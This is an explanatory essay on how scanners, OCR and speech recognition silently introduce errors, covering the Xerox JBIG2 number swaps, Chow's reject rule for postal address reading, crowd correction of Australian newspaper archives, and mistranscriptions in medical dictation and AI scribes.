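The other case came to light when Kriesel, a computer scientist in Bonn, reported in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that some Xerox office machines changed numbers while scanning pages to digital files. The cause was image compression, not OCR, which was switched off. The machines were only saving a picture of the page, which did not require software to read the digits.

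The pictures used JBIG2, a format that keeps files of scanned text small. A common way to compress a page for it works like this:

1. The software cuts the image into small patches, such as individual printed characters.
2. It groups patches that look alike.
3. It stores one patch from each group and records every place on the page where that patch belongs.

A page with two hundred 6s may then need only one picture of a 6. A setting determines how alike two patches must be to share a picture, as PDF Tools' *Is JBIG2 soon banned?* explains. If the setting is too loose, the software can group a 6 with an 8, and anyone who opens the file will see an 8 where the 6 was.

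A more careful method, soft pattern matching, also stores the differences between each patch and the one that replaces it, so the original image can be rebuilt exactly. Kriesel could not inspect Xerox's code, but he concluded that the machines had skipped this step. JBIG2 specifies how to decode a file and lets manufacturers choose how to compress it, so the standard itself was not at fault.

The false 8s in the Xerox scans were sharp copies of real 8s from the same page, in the same typeface and size. They lacked the blur that most people expect in a badly compressed image, which would have warned readers that a digit might be wrong. People also tend to trust a scan more than the text a program has read from it, and they check the text against the scan. If the scan itself is wrong, this check makes the error look correct.

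### Xerox's response in 2013

Kriesel discovered the problem on 24 July 2013 and told Xerox the next day. Its support staff had never heard of it, although some reproduced it on their own machines. After a week without a solution, he published a blog post, which spread around the world within a day. Readers reported the same problem on their own machines, and some suggested JBIG2 compression as the cause.

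On 6 August a reader found a small notice about character substitution in his machine's administration menu. The notice appeared only when somebody changed the compression setting. That afternoon a Xerox vice-president told Kriesel that the company knew substitutions could occur in one mode, which Xerox had named "normal", and that the roughly 300-page manual mentioned this in two places.

The company then assured customers that they would see no substitutions at the factory settings, which were a compression mode called "higher" and a resolution of at least 200 dots per inch. Two days later Kriesel got wrong numbers in that mode at 300 dots per inch. Next he tested the remaining mode, "highest", and reported the results in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*. The files grew from 21 to 34 to 67 kilobytes as he raised the quality, so the settings were evidently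 taking effect, but every file contained wrong numbers.

Xerox confirmed on 12 August that an eight-year-old bug in its software could alter numbers in all three modes. It released the first patches on 22 August. Kriesel had tested one beforehand and found that it removed pattern matching altogether.

In a Q&A dated 13 August, Xerox (2013) still described substitution as unlikely for normal office documents at the factory settings, and associated the problem with "stress documents", such as pages with small type, stray marks or repeated scanning. Kriesel replied that the machines also changed characters that were small but perfectly readable, and in his tests a single page was enough to find errors. These accounts are compatible, because his test pages were full of small digits. An ordinary letter may well have been copied correctly, but price lists and building plans often contain small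 digits, and one wrong figure in them can do a lot of damage.

The damage the bug did is hard to estimate. Kriesel warned that it could lead to wrong invoices, unsafe bridges and incorrect doses of medicine, but these were possibilities, not recorded accidents. Companies that contacted him did not want publicity, including some that used the scans where safety or security was at stake. The lack of reported accidents is therefore weak evidence that none happened.

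### What exposed the errors

Kriesel first noticed the problem because a copied building plan listed one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as only 14. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85. Somebody noticed several weeks after the scan, because the column should have been in ascending order. In both cases, the wrong number conflicted with other information on the page. An altered telephone number, or an altered price in an unsorted list, would probably have gone unnoticed.

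These chance discoveries led to a more systematic test. Kriesel printed pages of numbers in small type, scanned them, read the scans with OCR, and compared the results with the original numbers. Because OCR also makes mistakes, he checked the mismatches by eye. The test could catch a wrong digit even if it didn't look odd, because he knew what each digit should be. Researchers found the gene-name errors in much the same way. Zeeberg's programs compared names with a list of real genes, and Ziemann's software searched for dates where no date belonged.

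Scanning a page twice and comparing the results would have been a less reliable check. It would have revealed the problem on one of Kriesel's machines, which produced different wrong numbers on each run, but not on another, which made the same errors every time.

### Why the remedies did not depend on users

A few observant people found both problems, but getting everyone else to watch for them was much harder. The advice to Excel users was correct but reached too few of them, and Xerox's advice to check the factory settings, which reached the press within days, was wrong. Users also had little chance to learn from experience, because a converted gene name or a false 8 seldom caused trouble that anyone could trace to the software. The HGNC therefore changed the gene names, and Xerox changed the compression, to remove the conditions that produced the errors.

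Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) went further and prohibited compression by pattern matching from 16 March 2015, according to Johnson (2015), in *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*. The ban is part of its guideline for offices that scan paper documents and then destroy them. According to the Bundesarchiv, the country's federal archive, federal agencies may do this only if the scan matches the paper in appearance and content, and the guideline can serve as the technical standard the law requires. The Swiss coordinating agency for electronic archives had recently adopted a similar requirement.

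The German rule appears to allow JBIG2 without pattern matching and does not name the format, although Kriesel's timeline describes it as a ban on JBIG2 in archives. The rule's ban on pattern matching goes further than the Xerox bug required, because it includes soft pattern matching, which loses no information when it works properly. The 2017 version of the BSI's guideline justifies the ban on the grounds that even when the software works correctly, nobody can establish with enough legal certainty that the scan matches the original.

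The same guideline lets offices that scan large numbers of routine documents inspect only a sample by eye. Sampling is a reasonable way to find missing pages or a badly adjusted scanner, but it would probably miss a wrong digit that looks clean. The rule on compression guards against that error in advance. BSI's *Ersetzendes Scannen (RESISCAN)* (2020), a checklist for auditors, includes the choice of a suitable compression method as a mandatory item.

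Xerox had no central list of its customers, so it was unclear how many of the hundreds of thousands of affected machines ever received the patch. The patch also could not correct digits in existing scans, and offices that had thrown away the paper originals had nothing to check those scans against.

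## Optical character recognition in the post and in libraries

OCR can misread a page even when the scan is perfect, whereas the Xerox bug corrupted the scan itself. The US Postal Service and the National Library of Australia both used OCR on a huge scale but handled its errors differently. The Postal Service had people type in doubtful addresses before the mail went out. The library put millions of newspaper articles online uncorrected and let readers fix the errors later.

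### How a program reads a page

Old newspapers are some of the hardest material for OCR because the print is small, the columns are narrow and the paper is often stained. Holley (2009), in *How Good Can It Get?*, describes how the software that her team used at the National Library of Australia worked:

1. The scanning or OCR software cleans the image. It straightens the lines, removes specks and usually converts the page to pure black and white.
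2. The OCR program divides the page into blocks of text, then into lines, words and single characters.
3. It compares each character with stored patterns, considers several candidates and picks the best one. It also gives its choice a confidence score, for example from 0 to 9.
4. It looks up each word in a dictionary. If the word is there, the program may raise the scores of its characters.

OCR confuses letters that look alike, whereas autocorrect mostly has to allow for slips between neighbouring keys. OCR often reads "h" as "li", and Holley found "tlie" for "the" in one of every eight articles in the Australian collection.

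Dictionaries do not always make OCR more accurate. Holley's team added an official list of Australian place names to the software's built-in dictionaries and ran 45 sample pages through it. The results were worse than with no dictionary, and a second test six months later gave the same result. The National Library of New Zealand had tried the same thing and its results had improved. Nobody could explain the difference, because the software's maker would not disclose how it combined two dictionaries.

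### What 98% accuracy means

Character accuracy is the share of characters on a page that the software reads correctly. A word is right only if all its letters are. At 98% character accuracy, if errors fall at random, a five-letter word is correct with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, so roughly one such word in ten is wrong.

| Character accuracy | Five-letter words wrong | Ten-letter words wrong |
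|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 10% |
| 98% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 41% | 65% |
| 71% | 82% | 97% |

In practice, errors cluster in smudged or faded patches, so they usually affect fewer words than the table indicates. Long words are still more likely than short ones to contain errors, which makes it harder to search for surnames and place names, since these are often long.

Holley reports raw accuracy between 71% and 98.02% on 45 pages chosen to represent newspapers from 1803 to 1954, but these percentages are the software's own confidence scores. If 71% were the true accuracy, 145 characters in a 500-character paragraph would be wrong. Holley warns that OCR contractors often treat confidence and accuracy as the same thing. Measuring accuracy requires a person to compare the text with the page, which is too slow for a large collection. One contractor suggested doing this for a sample and using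 the result to convert confidence scores into estimated accuracy, but Holley knew of nobody who had tried it.

### When a machine should decline to answer

Even imperfect confidence scores are useful, because they let a program pass its most doubtful readings to a person. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) worked out how to do this with the lowest expected loss. Chow was working for Burroughs, an American maker of office machines, at the time.

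Let q be the probability that the program's best reading is right, e the cost of an error, and r the cost of having a person key in the text. Accepting the reading costs (1 − q) × e on average, while rejecting it costs r. Accepting is therefore cheaper when (1 − q) × e is less than r, that is, when

q > 1 − r/e.

This is now called Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it with the cost of an error set to 1, so the threshold is 1 minus the cost of rejecting.

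Suppose, for illustration, that keying an address costs 3 cents and sending a letter to the wrong place costs 60 cents. The threshold is 1 − 3/60, or 0.95. A reading with a 97% chance of being right has an expected error cost of 1.8 cents, which is less than the cost of keying, so the machine should accept it. At 90% the expected error cost is 6 cents, so the machine should send the image to a keyer.

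As with the handwritten invoices, an average can be misleading. If the machine's confidence is 99% for 800 letters in a thousand and 80% for the other 200, the average is 95.2%, just above the threshold. But accepting every reading would cost $28.80 in errors, while keying the doubtful 200 would reduce the total cost to $10.80.

Chow's rule is closely related to the checking rule p × d × L > c, with p = 1 − q and a check that always finds the right answer. But keyers make mistakes too. If they get 1% of addresses wrong, each rejection costs another 0.6 cents on average, and the threshold falls to 0.94.

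Raising the threshold for accepting a reading reduces errors but sends more work to people. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the general relation between the error and rejection rates. When errors and rejections are hard to put on the same scale, for instance when an error might harm a patient and a rejection costs a few minutes' wages, an organisation can set a maximum error rate for accepted readings and accept as many as possible within it, or fix the share it accepts and minimise errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that these two approaches lead to the same kind of rule as weighing errors and rejections on one scale. The rule rejects a case when its expected loss is above a threshold, and the three approaches differ only in how they set that threshold.

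The rule depends on good estimates of q, because the reject option can't catch an error that the software is confident about. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. In the postal illustration, if readings scored at 97% are right only 85% of the time, each one that the machine accepts costs an average of 9 cents in errors, while a keyer could have handled it for 3 cents.

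### The US Postal Service's encoding centres

In the 1990s the Postal Service's machines could read fewer than half of addresses, according to USPS Link's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone*, so the Service built remote encoding centres. When a machine could not read an address, it sent an image to a centre, where a worker called a keyer typed in the missing parts while the letter stayed at the sorting plant.

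The first centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, and the Postal Service expected it to last ten years, as The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) recounts. By 1997 there were 55 centres, and their workers handled 19 billion images that year. At one time the centres employed about 32,000 keyers, according to The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union.

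Handwriting was the main difficulty. Machines sorted only 2% of hand-addressed mail in 1997 but about 53% two years later, according to Mayer in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*. The Postal Service then hired Lockheed Martin to raise the figure to 80% by 2001. The contract rewarded the company both for reading more handwriting and for making fewer errors. If it had paid only for reading more, the company could have raised the figure by lowering the threshold for accepting uncertain readings.

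The centres closed as the machines improved, and since 2014 only the one in Salt Lake City has remained. USPS Link reported in 2024 that machines could read about 99% of addresses, but the centre still received about 2.3 million images a day, or roughly 840 million a year, less than 5% of the 1997 total. A Postal Service vice president told Mayer in 1999 that the centres might never become obsolete, because there might always be some mail that computers could not read. So far that forecast has been more accurate than the original ten-year estimate.

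The 99% is the share of addresses the machines could read without help, and it doesn't measure how many of those they got wrong. The Postal Service has some protection against such errors because a carrier or resident may notice that a letter has come to the wrong house. People are much less likely to notice a misread word in a newspaper archive.

The easier addresses also disappeared from the keyers' work, and the centre's manager, Barbara Batin, told The Postal Record that the remaining images took longer to decipher. Slower work raises the cost of keying each image. Under Chow's rule, a higher keying cost lowers the threshold, so the machine should accept readings that are slightly more doubtful. In the illustration, if r doubled to 6 cents, the threshold would fall from 0.95 to 0.90.

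Keyers still have to process an address in about four seconds, and the centre tests them twice a week on speed and accuracy. The machines fail on some addresses because the sender has put the lines in the wrong order, and on others because there is hardly any address at all. One envelope was addressed to "the yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore". It had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the local post office, hoping somebody there would know the house.

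Postal services can also reduce rejections by making addresses easier for machines to read. Batin said that representatives of Canada Post once visited the centre to learn the method, but decided to require customers to print their addresses instead. That saves the cost of keying but shifts the work to senders. Batin doubted that the US Postal Service would do the same, because its customers value handwriting on letters from their families.

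### Newspapers published with their errors

A newspaper page can contain thousands of words, and paying people to type all the doubtful ones would cost far more than paying them to type an occasional address. The National Library of Australia paid its contractors to correct only headlines, subtitles, authors' names and the first four lines of each article, to 99.5% accuracy. It put the rest of the text online as the software had read it. The corrections made search results easier to judge at a glance.

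Readers could check a strange word against the scanned page shown beside the text. This works well once they have found the article, but searching is harder because the search engine looks through the faulty text. Holley counted 30,000 articles containing "Sydnoy". If OCR has misread every mention of Sydney in an article, a search for "Sydney" will omit that article without any sign that it is missing.

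The library's lead system architect suggested letting the public correct the text. Holley knew of no other library that had tried this, and the team was unsure whether anyone would bother. The library launched the feature without publicity in July 2008. In the first twelve weeks about 1,200 people corrected 700,000 lines in 50,000 articles, and one of them corrected 50,000 lines. Readers did not need to log in and nobody moderated the changes, but the library knew of no deliberate vandalism. Some users told the library they found the work addictive.

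The newspapers are now part of Trove, the library's online collection. GLAM Workbench's *Corrections of OCRd text in Trove's newspapers* counts 249.8 million articles, of which 15.9 million, or 6.4%, have at least one correction. An article counts as corrected if somebody has fixed a single line, so this figure overstates how much of the text has been corrected.

Corrections are common where readers care about the details. About 74% of family notices (births, marriages and deaths) have at least one correction, compared with 3% of advertisements. Every article from 1803 to 1807 has been corrected at least once. This roughly follows the checking rule, though nobody planned it. A family historian who has found an ancestor's wedding is already comparing the name with the page, so fixing an error takes little extra effort, and a correct name is very useful to the next relative who searches for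 it. But the pattern depends on what today's readers find interesting, so a historian of advertising gets much less help.

Trove's *Text Correction* also asks correctors to match the printed text, even if the newspaper misspelt a name. If the actor Lottie Lyell appears throughout an article as "Lottie Lyall", the transcript should keep "Lyall", and the reader can add a note with the usual spelling. Searches also cover the notes, so people can find the article under either spelling.

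### Sending hard words to strangers

reCAPTCHA applied the reject option to old books and newspapers without having to pay keyers. A CAPTCHA is a test on a website that asks visitors to type distorted letters to show that they are human. In 2008 von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA*, described a version that used words from scanned pages:

1. Two OCR programs read the same page. The system marks a word as suspicious if they disagree about it or if it is not in an English dictionary.
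2. A website visitor sees the suspicious word beside a control word whose answer the system already knows. If the visitor gets the control word right, the system records the other answer as a plausible guess.
3. Each person's answer counts as one vote and each OCR program's as half a vote. A reading needs at least 2.5 votes to win.

Two people can settle the reading of a word if they agree with each other and with one of the programs, and two people's answers were enough for about 68% of words. If six people give up on a word before any reading is accepted, the system discards it as unreadable.

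Disagreement between the two programs was a good enough sign of a misreading that the system did not need an exact probability for each word. At least one program had misread about 96% of the suspicious words. Both had correctly read 99.74% of the other words, which made up about three-quarters of a typical book.

Von Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, containing 24,080 words. Standard OCR got 83.5% of the words right and reCAPTCHA got 99.1%, leaving 216 errors. The two professional transcribers whose work served as the answer key had originally made 189 errors. Many of reCAPTCHA's errors arose before anyone saw the words. For example, when both OCR programs skipped a word, the system never showed it to visitors, so they could not correct it.

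In its first year, reCAPTCHA used over 1.2 billion answers to decipher more than 440 million words. Each answer took about 13 seconds, as long as an ordinary CAPTCHA, so users did almost no extra work. This made it sensible to reject the OCR reading of a quarter of all words, which would have been very expensive for a library that had to hire typists.

### When faulty text misleads historians

Historians often use digitised newspapers to count words as well as to find articles. Random errors should matter less for counting, since a common word will usually be read correctly often enough to show a pattern. Strange, McNamara and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Mining for the Meanings of a Murder*, using coverage of nineteen-year-old Frank Walworth's shooting of his father, Mansfield, in New York in 1873.

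The researchers suspected that newspapers became more sympathetic to Frank after the court heard his father's threatening letters to his mother. They compared the words used before and after that point, first in the raw OCR text and then in a corrected version. About 82% of the words in the raw text were in a dictionary, and 98% after correction. They also labelled each article by type so they could compare only editorials and letters, where opinions were most likely to appear.

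Strange and colleagues concluded that correction was desirable but not essential, and that labelling the articles made more difference. Most of the words that stood out clearly in the corrected text also stood out in the raw text. But of the 751 words whose frequency changed by a statistically significant amount in the raw editorials and letters, only 48% also did so in the corrected version. Results from the raw text were more reliable for a list of words expressing moral judgment. Of the 16 that changed significantly in the corrected text, 15 also did so in the raw text, along with eight that did not change significantly in the corrected text.

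One of the false results concerned the word "maudlin". In the raw text it appeared three times before the letters and never afterwards, which counted as a significant fall. But OCR had misread a later "maudlin" as "inaudlin", and the word was so rare that correcting this one error made the difference no longer significant. Two of the three early uses also came from the same sentence, which one newspaper had quoted from another, so the count would not have been good evidence of a change in public opinion even with perfect OCR.

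The comparison does not isolate the effect of OCR errors, because some of the difference between the two versions must come from the duplicate and irrelevant passages that the team removed while making corrections. In earlier studies that Strange and colleagues review, OCR errors had little effect on grouping similar documents or classifying texts by style, but they did more damage when software had to identify topics, find the ends of sentences or label parts of speech.

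Errors can also affect which sources historians use. The team's scans of the *New York Times* were 94.5% accurate, but those of the *Albany Argus*, an important newspaper in the state capital, were only 65% accurate. Correcting the *Argus* would have taken so much work that the researchers left most of it out. A study that drops its worst scans may describe the opinions of big-city newspapers, even if the remaining text is accurate.

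Correcting the text by hand took about a hundred hours, roughly as long as an efficient typist would have needed to type it, so the researchers questioned whether OCR had saved any time on a collection of this size. They made only limited use of automatic correction because they preferred a garbled word to one wrongly "corrected". A reader can spot "inaudlin" and check the page, but is likely to miss a wrong word that makes sense.

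### Language models as readers of old pages

Language models have made that choice more important. They can read a page image directly or clean up the text from an older OCR program, and in both cases they use the surrounding words. Holley hoped for something like this in 2009. Her example was "rich coal scam", which a program with a model of ordinary English could correct to "rich coal seam".

The same method could also change "scam" to "seam" in a report that really was about a coal scam. If part of the page is unreadable, a language model may fill the gap with a name or figure that fits the sentence but was never printed. It may also modernise an old spelling or change "Lyall" to "Lyell", which Trove's human correctors are told not to do. A dictionary test would give such text a high score because every word in it is real. The model could also inflate a count of how often a term appears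 by adding false examples, whereas older software would mostly have missed some uses of the term.

A library can reduce this risk by keeping the raw OCR text and the page image alongside the model's version. It can then list the words the model changed and have people check them against the page image, much as reCAPTCHA showed website visitors the words on which two programs disagreed. This check will miss any word that the OCR misread and the model left unchanged.

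## Speech recognition in dictation, telephone menus and captions

Speech recognition errors are harder to check than errors in a digitised newspaper, where a reader can compare a doubtful word with the scanned page. Speech leaves at most a recording, which takes about as long to replay as the words took to say. Most of the good evidence about these errors comes from doctors, who have dictated notes to computers for decades. Callers to automated telephone lines met similar errors but could usually correct them, while many viewers who read captions could not tell that a word was wrong.

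### From sound to words

Dictation software of the 1990s and 2000s used the same noisy-channel method as Kernighan's spelling corrector, with a voice in place of a keyboard:

1. The software cuts the recording into slices about a hundredth of a second apart and measures the strength of different frequencies in each.
2. An acoustic model, trained on recorded speech, scores how well the slices fit the sounds of each candidate word. A pronunciation dictionary lists those sounds.
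3. A language model scores how likely each sequence of words is in ordinary text.
4. The software multiplies the two scores and outputs the sequence with the highest product.

The recogniser searches for the words W that maximise P(A | W) × P(W), where A is the recorded sound, P(A | W) is the acoustic score and P(W) is the language score.

In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues report a signed hospital note that mentioned a "grown mass" where the physician had said "groin mass". Suppose the sound fitted "grown" four times as well as "groin". If "groin mass" were only twice as common as "grown mass" in the language model's training text, the software would favour "grown" by two to one. In medical notes, "groin mass" might be a hundred times as common, and a model trained on them would favour "groin"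 by 25 to one. This is why companies sold medical editions of their dictation software.

In *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, Zhou explains that this kind of software cannot output a word that is missing from its dictionary. Its errors are therefore correctly spelled words, so a spelling checker misses them. When a doctor said "hypomimia", meaning reduced facial expression, the software wrote "There is no facial Miami". That mistake is easy to notice. "She is on Lasix" is harder to catch because Lasix is a real drug. The doctor had said "lithium", and the only clue to the error was a mention of the patient's bipolar disorder elsewhere in the note.

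Newer recognisers use a single neural network that turns sound into text, usually building words from fragments. They can spell words that were not in their training data, but training also makes their output fluent, so most of their errors still look like ordinary language.

Zhou's team tried to build a checker for such errors. Their best model flagged 93% of the sentences that contained an error, and 72% of its flags were right. But about half the sentences in the test contained errors, and the figures imply that the model also flagged roughly a third of the correct ones. In a note where one sentence in twenty is wrong, about one flag in eight would be right, and doctors would soon learn to ignore the flags. Another model, designed to catch words that didn't suit the document as a whole, such as "Lasix", did much worse.

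### Word error rate and the missing "no"

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

To calculate the word error rate, a program lines up the output with a correct transcript and counts the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). The total of these three counts is the edit distance from the autocorrect section, measured in words instead of letters. N is the number of words the person spoke.

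In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a doctor said "initiated on lamotrigine therapy" and the software wrote "initiated on layman will try therapy". It substituted "layman" for the drug's name, deleted nothing, and inserted "will" and "try". The doctor spoke four words, so the word error rate is (1 + 0 + 2) / 4, or 75%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software inserts enough words.

The word error rate gives every word the same weight. If the software drops "no" from "no evidence of cancer" in a 200-word report, the rate is 1/200, or 0.5%. If it confuses "a" with "the" ten times in a report of the same length, the rate is 5%, but nobody is harmed. Zhou and colleagues found that reversals of meaning do occur in practice. The software transcribed "the patient disagreed" as "the patient did agree", and in another case it inserted "no", making a bile duct obstruction appear absent. Zhou's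 team therefore asked two physicians to judge separately which errors could plausibly affect a patient's care.

### What a second person caught

One study followed 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist edited the result, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared these three versions with their own careful transcript of each recording.

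| Version | Errors per 100 words | Notes with any error | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 7.4 | 209 | 468 | 138 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 129 | 41 | 32 |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 92 | 21 | 17 |

Transcriptionists removed about 94% of all errors. Physicians then removed only 29% of the remaining errors but about half of the clinically significant ones, which suggests that they read mainly to check the medical meaning.

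Some physicians evidently signed notes without reading them closely. Where transcriptionists cannot make out the recording, they mark a gap for the physician to fill in. This reject option works only if someone deals with the rejected cases. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

The most worrying errors produced sentences that read normally. In one case, a physician prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", which left an ordinary instruction to take the drug every four hours, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored the missing words.

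### Radiologists as their own editors

Transcriptionists cost money and add delay. In the notes that Zhou and colleagues studied, the edited text came back after an average of three and a half hours. Many hospitals therefore moved to systems in which doctors correct the text themselves on screen. Radiologists were among the first to use these systems.

*Voice Recognition Dictation* (Pezzullo, Tung and colleagues, 2007) compared speech recognition with conventional transcription. Radiologists took 50% longer to dictate with speech recognition, even though their reports were 24% shorter. Errors appeared in 90% of these reports before the radiologists signed them and in 35% afterwards, compared with 10% of conventionally transcribed reports. Because radiologists' time is expensive, the extra dictation time cost $6.10 more per case than a transcriptionist would have. The practice had assigned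 checking to the person with the highest checking cost, which is c in the checking rule.

The 35% isn't directly comparable with the 42% of signed notes that contained errors in Zhou and colleagues' study. They counted every wrong word in notes that averaged about 500 words, so a higher share is unsurprising. The comparison with transcribed reports at the same practice is better evidence that radiologists were poor editors.

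Leslie Quint, a radiologist at the University of Michigan, looked for errors in 256 signed reports on CT scans, most of them for patients with known or suspected cancer. According to *Radiologists underestimate overlooked SR report errors*, an article in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, 59 reports contained errors that could mislead or confuse a reader. The article gives this share as 22%, but 59 out of 256 is 23%. Wrong words were the most common error, followed by nonsense phrases and missing words.

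Quint's team also asked the department's radiologists how often its reports contained such errors. Of the 88 who replied, 55 thought the figure was 10% or less, and only eight chose the range that included the actual rate. More than half put their own rate below 5%. One radiologist then checked 100 of their own reports and found significant errors in 25. People also underestimate error rates with other tools, and a later section discusses why.

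A second reader seemed to help. Errors appeared in 18% of reports signed by both a trainee and a senior radiologist, compared with 24% of those signed by a senior radiologist alone. Nuance, which made the software, recommended that doctors edit their own text if it recognised at least 95% of their words, and use a transcriptionist otherwise. This rule passes all of a speaker's text to another person, instead of only the words the software is unsure of. But the threshold is lenient, because at 95% a doctor still has 25 errors to find in a 500-word report.

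Doctors may also look for errors in the wrong places. Zhou's team watched ten physicians write notes about fictional patients, both by dictating and by typing. The physicians missed 26 of the software's errors, all of them in non-medical words such as pronouns, articles and negations. When asked which errors were most common, they mostly mentioned the names of people and drugs.

The same experiment suggests that the software should not be blamed for every error. The typed notes contained 57 uncorrected errors and the dictated ones 30, although with so few physicians the difference could be due to chance.

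### The disclaimer and the signature

Some doctors responded by adding a standard warning to every note. In one version, they told readers that the software often makes errors with grammar and similar-sounding words, and asked them to disregard these errors. When some medical staff asked to add this wording to their records, Horty Springer (2016), a law firm that advises hospitals, said it was not a good idea.

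The firm quoted WPS GHA, a contractor that handles claims for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The contractor had noticed the new trend and told doctors that such disclaimers "do not remove that responsibility". A doctor's signature confirms that the record is complete and accurate, so the doctor is responsible for a mistake whether software or a typist made it. Horty Springer added that a disclaimer could make matters worse, because an injured patient's lawyer could present it as proof that the doctor had been too busy to check. The firm's evidence on how juries react was thin and came partly from an internet message board, but the legal reasoning does not depend on it.

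At Beaumont Health, an American hospital system, Zimmie, Tu and Beydoun found several physicians using similar wording and told them to delete it from their templates. The three gave the same two reasons, that the wording offers no legal protection and that it draws attention to possible errors.

Friends accept "damn autocorrect!" as an excuse because they can usually work out what the sender meant. But a nurse who reads that a patient takes oxycodone every four hours has no way to tell that two words are missing. A disclaimer on every note doesn't help, because it doesn't show which notes are wrong or where. It leaves the reader to check for errors, which only someone with the recording or a good memory of the patient can do.

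Medicare guidance dated July 2025 extends the rule to newer tools by requiring a clinician's signature on records that dictation software or AI has transcribed, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*. Courts have treated lawyers who sign filings with invented citations in much the same way.

Doctors who skip a check are unlikely to be sued over it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them less reason to check than the lawyers' warnings might suggest. Topaz and colleagues, who worked with Zhou, examined about 51,000 closed malpractice claims and found only nine in which a speech recognition error had contributed to harm. Many harmful errors probably never lead to a claim, or nobody traces them to the software.

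### Telephone menus

Early telephone systems avoided many errors by recognising only a few words. In the early 1990s AT&T began to handle operator-assisted calls with software that recognised five phrases, including "collect" and "operator". Later menus let callers name a city or describe a problem in their own words, which created many more opportunities for error.

Designers of telephone menus handled recognition errors by sorting callers' answers according to the software's confidence. If confidence was high, the system acted on the answer. If it was middling, the system asked something like "Did you say Boston?" If it was low, the system asked the caller to repeat the answer or transferred the call to a person. Confirmation questions work well because the caller knows the right answer and can give it in a few seconds. It makes sense to confirm every transfer of money, but a caller who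 only wants the opening hours would find the question annoying. Some systems saved time by including the answer in the next question, such as "What day are you flying to Boston?", so that a caller who had said "Austin" could object.

Callers who were misunderstood tended to speak more slowly and exaggerate each syllable, as they might with a person who was hard of hearing. This often made recognition worse, because the software was trained on ordinary speech.

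Others pressed zero or kept saying "agent" until they reached a person. In 2005 the American entrepreneur Paul English published a list of ways to get past the menus of large companies, which became a popular website. Companies hid the option to speak to a person instead of offering it at the start of the menu, because every caller who chose it took up an employee's time. This left callers waiting longer.

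### Captions for people who cannot hear the original

A hearing viewer may notice when a caption differs from what the presenter said, but a deaf viewer has no easy way to check and little reason to suspect a caption that makes sense.

In 2014 the US Federal Communications Commission required television captions to match the spoken words, keep time with them, run for the whole programme and avoid covering important parts of the picture. It set no maximum error rate and made allowances for live programmes, where nobody has time to correct the text before it appears. For some live captions, a trained person listens to the programme and repeats every word into speech recognition software, speaking steadily and saying the punctuation aloud, so the software has to recognise only one familiar voice.

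Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had broadcasters score samples of their live subtitles with a formula that weights errors by their effect on meaning. A minor error counts as a quarter of a word, a standard error as half, and a serious error, which gives viewers a believable but false statement, as a whole word. This partly fixes word error rate's equal treatment of all errors, since a dropped "no" counts four times as much as a minor error. But a 200-word passage whose only error was a dropped "no" would still score 99.5%, above the usual target of 98%.

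### Speakers whom the software misheard more often

An average error rate can also hide large differences between speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. At least half the words were wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' recordings, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. Correcting a transcript with that many errors may take longer than typing it from scratch.

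The researchers also compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers, and a large gap remained. The main cause was therefore the acoustic models, not differences in grammar or vocabulary. The models' training data probably included too few recordings of Black speakers. The companies have since replaced these systems, so the rates are out of date.

For many years users did most of the adapting. Early dictation programs required a pause after every word, and buyers had to read passages aloud so that the software could adjust to their voices. When the software still got their words wrong, people often had to change how they spoke. In a 2021 study by Mengesha and colleagues, Black Americans who kept diaries about using voice technology described altering their speech to make the technology work.

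In Zhou's survey of clinicians, native English speakers reported spending less time on editing than their colleagues did. But Quint found no significant difference between native and non-native speakers in the errors left in signed reports. These results could both be true if non-native speakers work harder to reach the same standard. A study that looks only at finished documents would miss that extra effort.

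### Scribes that summarise the consultation

Since about 2023 many doctors have stopped dictating and use an AI scribe instead. The scribe records the conversation with the patient, transcribes it, and uses a language model to draft a note. Doctors like being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard. A cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* spent about 30% less time on documentation for each visit.

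The clinic's scribe, working in Dutch, also misrecognized words in familiar ways. It transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and wrote that a patient "reports no fun" when somebody had mentioned the heart drug nebivolol.

Older speech recognition software mostly got words wrong, but some newer recognisers also invent fluent text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of transcripts made by OpenAI's Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often when a recording contained long silences, and slightly more often when the speaker had aphasia, a language disorder that can cause such pauses.

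The summary can introduce further errors that word error rate doesn't measure. A good note leaves out most of the conversation, so it can't be scored by comparing it word for word with a transcript. Researchers have to decide which facts belong in the note and check whether the conversation supports everything in it.

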